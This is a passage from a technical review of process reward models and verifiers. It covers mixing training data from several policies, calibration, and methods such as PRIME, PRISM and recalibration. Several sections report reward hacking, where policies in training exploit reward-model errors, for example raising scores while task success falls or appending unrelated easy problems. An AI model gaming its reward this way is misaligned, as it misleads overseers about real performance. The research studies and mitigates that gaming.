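The poorly calibrated verifier in the last row was trained only on off-policy data, but it also had 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000, and twice as many failures as successes. The table shows how much a bad verifier can harm training. Measuring how much of that harm mixing can prevent would require training runs with two verifiers that differ only in their source policies.

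### An earlier test with far less data

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released December 2024) found a larger benefit from mixing on-policy and off-policy data. The on-policy data came from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder agent with 32 billion parameters, and the off-policy data came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pan, Wang and colleagues trained four verifiers to choose among the Qwen agent's attempts, which succeeded 20.6% of the time without a verifier.

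| Training data | Examples, if the verifier used its whole set | Result on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2,636 | About 27% in best-of-8 |
| On-policy only | 1,750 | Moderate improvement, less than mixed |
| Off-policy only | 886 | Levelled off at about 22% |
| Off-policy, with twice as many failures | 1,329 | Slightly worse than off-policy with few attempts |

The on-policy set had 875 successful trajectories and the off-policy set had 443, each with an equal number of failures, so the mixed set was about three times as large as the off-policy set and about 50% larger than the on-policy one. Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of candidates grew, so all four of these verifiers probably had too little data. The fourth verifier had 50% more examples than the third and did no better, but the extra examples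 were all failures.

The poor result with off-policy data is still surprising because the Qwen agent had learned from successful trajectories by GPT-4o and Claude. A verifier trained on largely the same trajectories barely helped to judge the agent's own attempts. The agent may make different mistakes from the two stronger models it learned to imitate.

### Two step-level datasets that were never mixed

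Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to running the same experiment with PRMs in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They built two datasets of about 260,000 examples each, one with solutions and completions from a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics and the other with solutions and completions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. They trained a separate PRM on each dataset, starting from Llama-3.1-8B both times, but did not train one on a mixture of the two.

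Their labels fall between the soft and hard Monte Carlo labels. If a share p of the completions from a step is right, the label is:

r = (1/η) ln(1 − p + p e^η)

When η is close to 0, this is the soft label p. As η grows, the label approaches 1 for any step with at least one right completion. If a quarter of the completions from a step succeed, its label is 0.48 with η = 2, used for the Mistral data, and 0.86 with η = 10, used for the DeepSeek data. The two datasets therefore differ both in their policies and in how high a label they give to steps with the same success rate.

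The PRMs chose among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, first for their own source policy and then for a stronger, unfamiliar one:

| PRM's training data | Target policy | One answer | Best-of-64 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | The same Mistral model | 29.4 | 41.3 | 17% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.8 | 53.5 | 19% |
| Mistral | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0 | 57.0 | 12% |
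| DeepSeek | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2 | 70.4 | 12% |

Both PRMs helped the unfamiliar policies, but less than they helped their own. The last column accounts for stronger policies having fewer errors to remove. On GSM8K, the Mistral PRM removed about half of its own policy's errors but only a fifth of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the policy gap described earlier, since scores based on the Mistral model's completions are too low for steps from which a stronger policy could finish the solution. More varied solutions alone would not close that gap.

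The target policy differed in strength as well as familiarity, so the gap does not measure the effect of a mismatch alone. Even a PRM trained on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's own solutions might have removed fewer of its errors, because the problems that policy still gets wrong are harder. Scores can also plateau at large N on the policy a PRM was trained on. With soft labels, the DeepSeek PRM scored between 50.2% and 51.2% on its own source policy for every N from 4 to 64.

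An outcome reward model did worse than the PRM when the policy changed. Trained on the Mistral data, it reached 88.1% accuracy when choosing among 64 GSM8K solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, no better than the 88.2% the policy reached with single answers. The PRM reached 90.7%.

### Adding a second policy to PRM800K

Another study did add solutions by a second policy to a step-level dataset. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) started with 350,000 training samples from PRM800K, whose solutions came from a single GPT-4 generator, and added different amounts of data generated with a Mistral model:

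| Mistral samples added | Total samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Score on PRMBench | Accuracy in reward-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350,000 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 46.9 |
| 50,000 | 400,000 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| 200,000 | 550,000 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 47.5 |

The first 50,000 Mistral samples raised F1 by more than 4 points, but another 150,000 did not raise it further, which suggests that the first gain did not come from volume. This fits the idea that a modest share of unfamiliar solutions, here an eighth of the training set, is enough to teach a PRM something new. However, the Mistral samples may also have brought different problems and a different balance of correct and faulty steps, so the gain is not clearly due to the new policy. A better baseline would have replaced the Mistral samples with 50,000 more from PRM800K.

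Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, held training set size fixed at 400,000 examples. They trained PRMs on PRM800K, Math-Shepherd, and a combination of the two. The combined set contains solutions by two source policies, and the PRM trained on it had the highest best-of-N accuracy at every N tested.

However, they also relabelled the combined set and kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the error's location, so the comparison changes the labels as well as the policies. The filter seems to have removed few examples, since about 1.2 million of 1.245 million remained, but the new labels could still have made a large difference. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen had already shown that labels alone can change a PRM's F1 by several points. A fair test of mixing would apply the same relabelling to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd separately.

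### Varied questions

Training data can also vary in its questions, and this is easy to confuse with variety of policies. Chen and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B, and used them to select programs. The table averages their results over four programming benchmarks:

| Target policy | One answer | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Programming PRM |
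|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | **60.0** | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | **65.2** | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | **65.5** | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did at least as well as the one trained on programming, and it beat the majority vote for all three policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that it recognises general patterns of reasoning. The programs and mathematical answers it selected were more similar to each other than unselected ones were (30.95 against 26.75), by a measure based on a reference model's gradients. In one example, it gave higher scores to passages in which the policy reconsidered its work. Some of the transfer may also come from the starting model, since a 72-billion-parameter model has learned a lot about programming before PRM training begins.

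This result is about new questions rather than new policies, since all three target policies come from the Qwen family and the study did not vary source policies within the mathematics data. Transfer between subjects also has limits. *VersaPRM* compared a set of mathematics solutions with an equally large set from many subjects, and the varied set led to better results across subjects. Because the sets were the same size, the improvement did not come from having more data. No similar comparison seems to exist for the number of source policies in a PRM's training data.

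More recent work on training data has varied factors other than the mix of policies. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) adds formally generated planning problems to PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, which changes the questions and the amount of data. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) compares different ways of choosing a quarter of one dataset's solutions, but doesn't vary which policies wrote them.

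For prompts, the closest evidence is still the proof verifier by Yang and colleagues, where the amount of data changed too. In the fixed-size tests with whole responses described earlier, mixing helped in Razin and colleagues' test but hurt in Fan and colleagues'.

The missing design has been used in synthetic speech detection. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) trained detectors on a fixed number of samples and varied how many speech generators produced them. The best overall detector was trained on 16 generators with 2,500 samples each, and adding generators helped far more than adding samples from the same ones. Classification accuracy improved strongly, but another error measure improved less consistently.

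A PRM might benefit less from added policies than a speech detector does from added generators. A speech detector has to recognise the traces that generators leave, and each new generator adds examples of them. A PRM should detect mistakes regardless of a policy's style, and different policies often make the same mistakes. Most of the experiments above use two or three source policies, which is too few to show whether the benefit keeps growing or stops after the first addition.

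## Is a broad reward model enough when the policy is new or keeps changing?

A broad reward model is a reasonable starting point for a new policy, but it is probably not enough for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps shifting toward solutions the reward model overrates. In the most direct test, a fixed PRM trained on solutions from two model families became less accurate as the policy trained, while PRMs continually updated on the policy's own solutions became more accurate. If a new policy stays fixed, a modest sample of its solutions can correct much of a PRM's overconfidence.

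### Why training finds errors that evaluation misses

An evaluation measures how well a PRM scores the solutions that a policy normally writes. An error that the policy makes once in 10,000 attempts hardly affects the result, but training can make that error common if the PRM overrates it.

Reinforcement learning often maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the policy as it was before training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses a standard formula for the policy that this objective leads to. If r(y) is the PRM's score for a next step y, and β is the weight of the penalty, then:

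π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the PRM scores the rare faulty step at 0.95 and every other step at 0.50. With β = 0.1, the probability of the faulty step rises from 0.01% to 0.9%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 45%. A sample of 1,000 attempts from the original policy has about a 10% chance of containing the step, so the developer probably has no label for it.

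Adding source policies helps if one of them makes the error more often. But a policy in training can also learn to write text that no ordinary model writes, such as the unrelated easy problems that appeared at the end of solutions in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Samples from ordinary models are unlikely to include such text, however many models are used.

Adding up step scores makes the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that training usually calculates a step's value by summing the rewards that follow it. The errors in those rewards then accumulate, and the policy can raise its total reward through a few steps with mistakenly high scores.

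### Rising reward and falling success

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, observed this kind of failure with agents in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The policy and the PRM were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters. Training went through three rounds, each with the same stages:

1. The current policy makes 10,000 attempts at the tasks.
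2. A PRM learns to predict the average outcome of the attempts that passed through each action.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the PRM's scores, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that made the attempts.

The penalty refers to the latest policy instead of the original one because the PRM should be most accurate near the policy that supplied its data. Choudhury also let a PRM choose among 16 candidate actions at every turn:

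| Policy | Success alone (%) | Success with a PRM choosing actions (%) | Policy that supplied the PRM's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9 | 67.9 | The same policy |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 | Policy before training |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | Policy after round 1 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 | Policy after round 2 |

In each round, the success rate rose and then levelled off, and a new PRM allowed it to rise again. But a PRM can still help after the policy changes. The first PRM helped the policy produced by round 1 solve 14 more of the 134 test tasks, compared with 4 more for the policy whose attempts it had learned from.

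Training the policy longer on one PRM did more damage. The success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising. A developer watching only the scores would have thought the policy was still improving.

Measuring the success rate is hard at scale, so Choudhury looked for another sign that the policy was exploiting a PRM. Several PRMs, each trained on a different part of the data, might have disagreed once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose. They had learned from attempts by the same policy, so they probably made the same mistakes. PRMs trained on different source policies might disagree more, which would be another reason to train on a varied pool of policies.

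### Updating the PRM as the policy trains

The obvious remedy is to keep training the PRM on the policy's latest solutions, but estimating step labels from completions takes about ten times as many samples as generating the solutions. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) presents PRIME, a method that avoids this extra sampling by updating the PRM using only the final outcomes that training already collects.

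PRIME's PRM is a language model, π_φ, that starts as a copy of a frozen reference model, π_ref. Its reward for a token y_t depends on how differently the two models rate that token after the same earlier text:

r(y_t) = c log [ π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) ]

The constant c is 0.05. If the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and a cross-entropy loss raises this score for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Training on outcomes therefore also trains the token rewards, without step labels.

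At each training step, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy and updates the PRM on the remaining solutions. The policy then learns from both the token rewards and the final outcomes. As with SWE-RM's hybrid reward, the outcomes limit how much the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model's errors.

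Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with training on outcomes alone, using a 7-billion-parameter policy. After 240 steps, average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcomes alone. Each PRIME step took 28% longer, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, so it took about half as much time.

#### A broad PRM against one that keeps learning

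Cui and colleagues also ran the experiment that bears most directly on broad reward models. They trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, then used it in three comparisons of reinforcement learning:

| PRM at the start | Updated on the policy's solutions? | Accuracy of the PRM during training | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Llama and Qwen solutions | No | Started high, then fell | Worst |
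| Trained on Llama and Qwen solutions | Yes | Rose | Better |
| Copy of the starting policy, no PRM training | Yes | Rose | Best |

Accuracy here means how often the PRM scored a right solution above a wrong one. The PRM in the last row at first could not tell right solutions from wrong ones, because it was identical to the reference model and so gave every token a reward of zero. It still led to a better policy than either broadly trained PRM. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the PRM and the policy from the same model reduces the distribution shift.

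This is good evidence that a fixed PRM can fall behind a changing policy, and that training it on two families does not prevent this. It is weaker evidence against AURORA's recipe, which uses more policies and judged step labels. Those labels could stay reliable for longer than a reward learned from outcomes, because they mark the actual mistake.

An earlier study of the same kind of PRM, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), also found that making the training solutions more diverse did not improve the PRM, although training on more solutions did.

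PRIME needs problems whose answers a program can check. It also does not produce a policy-agnostic PRM, because it trains the PRM alongside one policy.

### Reweighting old data

Where new labels are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the current policy's output. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for reward models that score whole responses. The training data consists of pairs of responses by the starting policy, π₁, with a label for the preferred one. After reinforcement learning has changed the policy to π_i, they retrain the reward model on the same pairs with this *importance weight*:

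w = [ π_i(a⁺) π_i(a⁻) ] / [ π₁(a⁺) π₁(a⁻) ]

Here a⁺ is the preferred response to a prompt and a⁻ is the rejected response to the same prompt. If the current policy is six times as likely as the old one to write a⁺ and half as likely to write a⁻, the pair's weight is 6 × ½ = 3, so it counts three times in the loss. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new responses or labels.

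Weights can only change how much existing examples count, so they cannot make up for missing ones. Weighting requires the old policy to have some chance of writing every response that the new policy can write. Language models meet this condition in theory, because they give every text a probability above zero. In practice, a response that the old policy would write once in a billion attempts will almost certainly not be in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. A top-p cutoff such as AURORA's breaks the condition even in theory, because it gives some responses a probability of zero.

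The weights can also become extreme, because changes in probability multiply across tokens. If each token in a 200-token response becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the weights at 10 and raise them to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is about 1.002 and a weight of 10⁻⁴³ becomes 0.91. Almost every pair then counts about as much as it would without weighting.

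Their method still led to better policies. For a 1-billion-parameter model that writes summaries, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 73.6%. A larger reward model acted as the judge. However, the method also changes the penalty so that it refers to the latest policy, much as in Choudhury's training. A set of single runs shows how much this contributes:

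| Training method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6 |
| With the new penalty only | 67.5 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

The new penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Because the weights are so close to 1, reweighting probably doesn't explain most of the rest, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the importance weights.

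### Teaching the PRM to overrate less

A developer can also try to correct the scores of overrated steps before the policy learns to produce them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that PRM training should treat overrating a wrong step as worse than underrating a right one, and uses best-of-N to show why.

Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right, and a reward model accepts all of these and 20% of the wrong ones. A solution picked at random from the accepted ones is then right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, no matter how many solutions the policy writes. If the reward model instead rejects every wrong solution and 20% of the right ones, the accuracy approaches 100% as the policy writes more solutions, because it becomes almost certain that the reward model accepts at least one right solution.

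The paper's method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same prefix. One step is right, with score r⁺, and the other is wrong, with score r⁻:

L = − log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The sigmoid function σ makes the loss smaller as the right step's score rises further above the wrong step's. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's score hard toward 0, although the order is already correct. PRISM's loss only widens the gap between the two scores, so it is less likely to lower the scores of good steps that resemble the wrong one.

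PRM800K supplies about 26,000 such pairs. PRISM raises this to about 220,000 without new human labels by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong next steps. In Ana's problem, "The change is 58 dollars" would count as wrong right after the step about the pens because it comes too early, even though it is true. The added pairs could teach the PRM to penalise policies that skip intermediate steps, which is a disadvantage if it has to score many styles of solution.

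Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors. Applying PRISM to this PRM reduced that to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. Training the PRM on the larger dataset with an ordinary loss still left it accepting 67% of the wrong steps, so the extra examples alone did not produce the improvement.

PRISM also improved best-of-N and beam search for both Qwen and Llama policies, especially the Llama policy, which belongs to a different family from the PRM. These tests used only 100 problems from MATH-500, but they suggest that a PRM can be made more useful for an unfamiliar policy without any samples from it.

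The results for reinforcement learning were mixed. These are the accuracies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy after training with each PRM:

| Benchmark | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Minerva | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the gain was on grade-school problems. PRISM's PRM also stays fixed during training, so at best it delays exploitation. A policy still has many errors to exploit in a PRM that accepts 47% of the wrong steps in a benchmark.

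### Critics that reason and follow the policy

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) uses a *critic* instead of a PRM. The critic predicts the current policy's probability of success from a prefix and keeps learning as the policy changes.

The critic's prediction is harder to exploit because training subtracts it from the outcome. If the critic predicts 0.6, the policy gets credit of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for what it wrote next when the solution turns out to be right, and −0.6 when it turns out to be wrong. An inflated prediction of 0.8 would lower both numbers by 0.2, so it would not favour the wrong continuation over the right one. By contrast, when a PRM score is used as a reward, an inflated score directly increases the reward for the overrated step.

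Shan and colleagues' critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, whereas ordinary critics produce a number immediately after reading the prefix. Shan and colleagues also include the policy's size and recent average success rate in the critic's prompt, which is information that PRMs normally lack, as Park and colleagues noted.

Shan and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, where lower is better:

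| Critic | Told about the policy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with a prompt only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| 8B model after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same 8B model after learning from the policy's outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

A description of the policy helped every critic, but learning from the policy's own outcomes helped much more. GPT-5 is far stronger than the policy it was judging, but it predicted the policy's success much less accurately than a small model that had learned from those outcomes. A broad PRM has the same problem if its scores are meant to estimate a new policy's chance of success.

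The reasoning critic also did better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar problems:

| Test problems | Ordinary critic's error | Reasoning critic's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME24 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Shan and colleagues suggest that this robustness also helps the critic keep up as the policy changes. The table is only indirect evidence for that, because it covers different problems but not different policies.

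After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO, which uses no critic. The gain of 1.5 percentage points over the ordinary critic is modest given that each training iteration used about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO, although the lead was still growing late in training.

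Like PRIME, the method produces a model for one policy. A critic that takes a description of the policy as input could in principle work for many policies, but Shan and colleagues trained theirs with only one. They mention a recent model, V₀, that is intended for any policy, but it predicts success only from the question, before the policy has written anything.

### Adjusting a PRM to a new but fixed policy

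A developer who only wants to select or search among a new policy's solutions does not have to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes during training. The remaining problems are that the new policy may write partial solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that the scores may estimate another policy's chances of reaching a correct answer.

RetrievalPRM (2025) addresses unfamiliar prefixes by looking up questions and steps similar to those being scored and giving them to the PRM as references. For Ana's problem, it might find another question about change and a step that adds two subtotals. The method needs no samples from the target policy, but it depends on a collection with good matches. Solutions from many policies would make such matches more likely, so a broad pool could be used for retrieval as well as training. But similar examples do not show how often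 the new policy will finish a solution correctly.

#### Measuring the new policy's success rate

Park and colleagues correct this second problem by measuring it. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The target policy writes solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. The same policy completes each prefix of these solutions several times.
3. The share of right completions becomes the label for the prefix.
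4. The developer replaces the PRM's final layer and trains only this layer on the labels.

With one eight-step solution per problem and eight completions per step, this would take 32,000 completions. That is far fewer than a new PRM would need, but it is not negligible, and the developer has to generate a new set for each policy.

The new layer predicts several *quantiles* of the success probability instead of one value. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true value should exceed in nine cases out of ten. The training loss for this quantile is 0.9 times the error when the prediction is too high and 0.1 times the error when it is too low. If the true probability is 0.4, a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of only 0.02.

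They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and six target policies. For four of them, the expected calibration error changed as follows:

| Target policy | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
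| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

On MATH-500, the original PRM was already fairly well calibrated for the Qwen policy and much worse for the two Llama policies. On AIME, it was badly calibrated for all of them. The near-perfect result for the smallest Llama model is weak evidence of a good PRM, because that model solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems with a single answer, so a PRM that always predicted failure would also be well calibrated.

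Simpler corrections, such as *temperature scaling*, which adjusts all scores with one formula, worked less well. They give two prefixes with the same original score the same corrected score, even if the new policy will probably finish only one of them correctly. The retrained layer can tell such prefixes apart because it uses the PRM's internal representation of the text.

The corrected scores made it possible to choose the number of solutions to sample separately for each problem. With the original scores, the procedure stopped after about one solution per problem on MATH-500, and Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was only 22.8%. With the corrected scores, the procedure used 64% of the full budget of 64 solutions, and accuracy rose to 46.2%, close to the 47.6% with all 64. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.7% with 23% of the budget, compared with 85.4% with the full budget.

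Park and colleagues used the recalibrated scores to decide how many solutions to sample, but still used the original PRM to choose among them. Their experiment therefore shows that recalibration can improve how computation is used, but it does not test whether recalibration corrects the order of steps when two policies need them ranked in opposite ways.

Ma and colleagues (2026) also recalibrate a PRM on a separate set of examples, but use *conditional optimal transport*. Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Suppose a PRM scores three prefixes 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the measured success rates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. In the simplest case, the method matches them in order, so 0.6 maps to 0.2, 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.7. The conditional version lets the map depend on the context, so a score of 0.8 can map to one success rate for an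 easy problem and another for a hard one. This method too requires measured success rates for the policy being scored.

#### Lowering uncertain scores

Qiao and colleagues propose a correction that needs no samples from the target policy. They first measured the PRM's errors on questions with images. Their PRM started from InternVL3-8B, and a much smaller model, InternVL2.5-2B, completed the prefixes. The PRM's scores for this weak policy were too high on average on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, especially the unfamiliar ones. When the policy did not change, the errors on familiar problems centred on zero.

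Their method, BayesianPRM, gives one PRM several scoring heads and combines the heads' scores in two stages. A small network first gives each head a weight according to how reliable it should be for the current prefix. It learns this from part of the training data that the heads have not used. The second stage shifts weight toward heads with lower scores. If head m has score r_m and weight α_m, its new weight is proportional to:

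α_m exp(−r_m/β)

Suppose three equally reliable heads score a prefix at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Their average is 0.67. With β = 0.2, the new weights are about 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77, and the combined score falls to 0.48. If all three heads gave 0.8, the combined score would stay at 0.8 for any value of β.

The second case shows how the correction can fail. Heads that have all learned a strong policy's success rates can agree on a score that is far too high for a weak policy, and the correction then does nothing. It works only to the extent that the heads disagree where the gap between policies is large. It also only lowers scores, so a target policy stronger than the completion policy would get scores even further below its true chances of success.

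In the main tests, BayesianPRM reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. It raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote. Without the shift toward lower scores, accuracy on the four benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.1 points lower. But InternVL3-8B, not the weak policy from the first measurement, wrote and completed the solutions in these tests. The results show that cautious scoring helps a PRM in general, but not how much of a large policy gap the method can close.

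### Combining a broad pool with data from the policy

The remedies differ in what they require from the target policy, and this decides whether one PRM can still serve every policy:

| Approach | Needed from the target policy | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training pool | Nothing | Sampling and labelling many policies' solutions |
| PRISM | Nothing | Building pairs of steps and retraining the PRM |
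| RetrievalPRM | Nothing | A search and a longer input for each score |
| BayesianPRM | Nothing | Several scoring heads and a small network |
| Reweighting | Its probabilities for the old responses | Retraining the reward model in each round |
| Recalibration by Park and colleagues or by Ma and colleagues | Success rates measured on a set of prefixes | Many completions for each new policy |
| PRIME | Solutions and outcomes throughout training | 28% more time per training step |
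| Reasoning critic | Solutions and outcomes throughout training | About 2.1 times the cost of PPO |

Only the first four are strictly policy-agnostic. Reweighting needs no new samples, but it still produces a reward model for one policy.

For a fixed policy, recalibration is the most natural addition to a broad PRM. The developer can keep the shared model and train a separate final layer for each policy. This suits a PRM trained on judged labels, such as AURORA's, because its scores were not designed to predict a policy's success. The developer can then use the original scores to rank solutions and the recalibrated scores to decide how many to sample.

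A broad pool could also make reweighting more stable. With K source policies in equal shares, the old probability in the weight becomes an average:

w(a) = π_target(a) / [ (1/K) Σ_k π_k(a) ]

Like the concentrability coefficient, this weight is at most K for a source policy and has no such limit for a new one. It will still be smaller wherever at least one source policy writes similar text. The developer needs each source policy's probabilities for the responses, which rules out many models available only through a company's API. PRISM is easier to combine with a broad pool because it can form pairs from the labelled steps of any policy's solutions.

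Cui and colleagues' results suggest that, in reinforcement learning, broad training in advance adds little once the PRM can learn from the policy's own outcomes. A broad PRM is more useful where no program can check the answers, as with many proofs. In those cases, a developer could periodically pause training, collect the solutions that the PRM currently scores highest, have a judge label their steps and add them to the PRM's training pool. A policy that is learning to exploit the PRM will produce many solutions that the PRM overrates. Lightman and colleagues selected solutions for PRM800K in a similar way.
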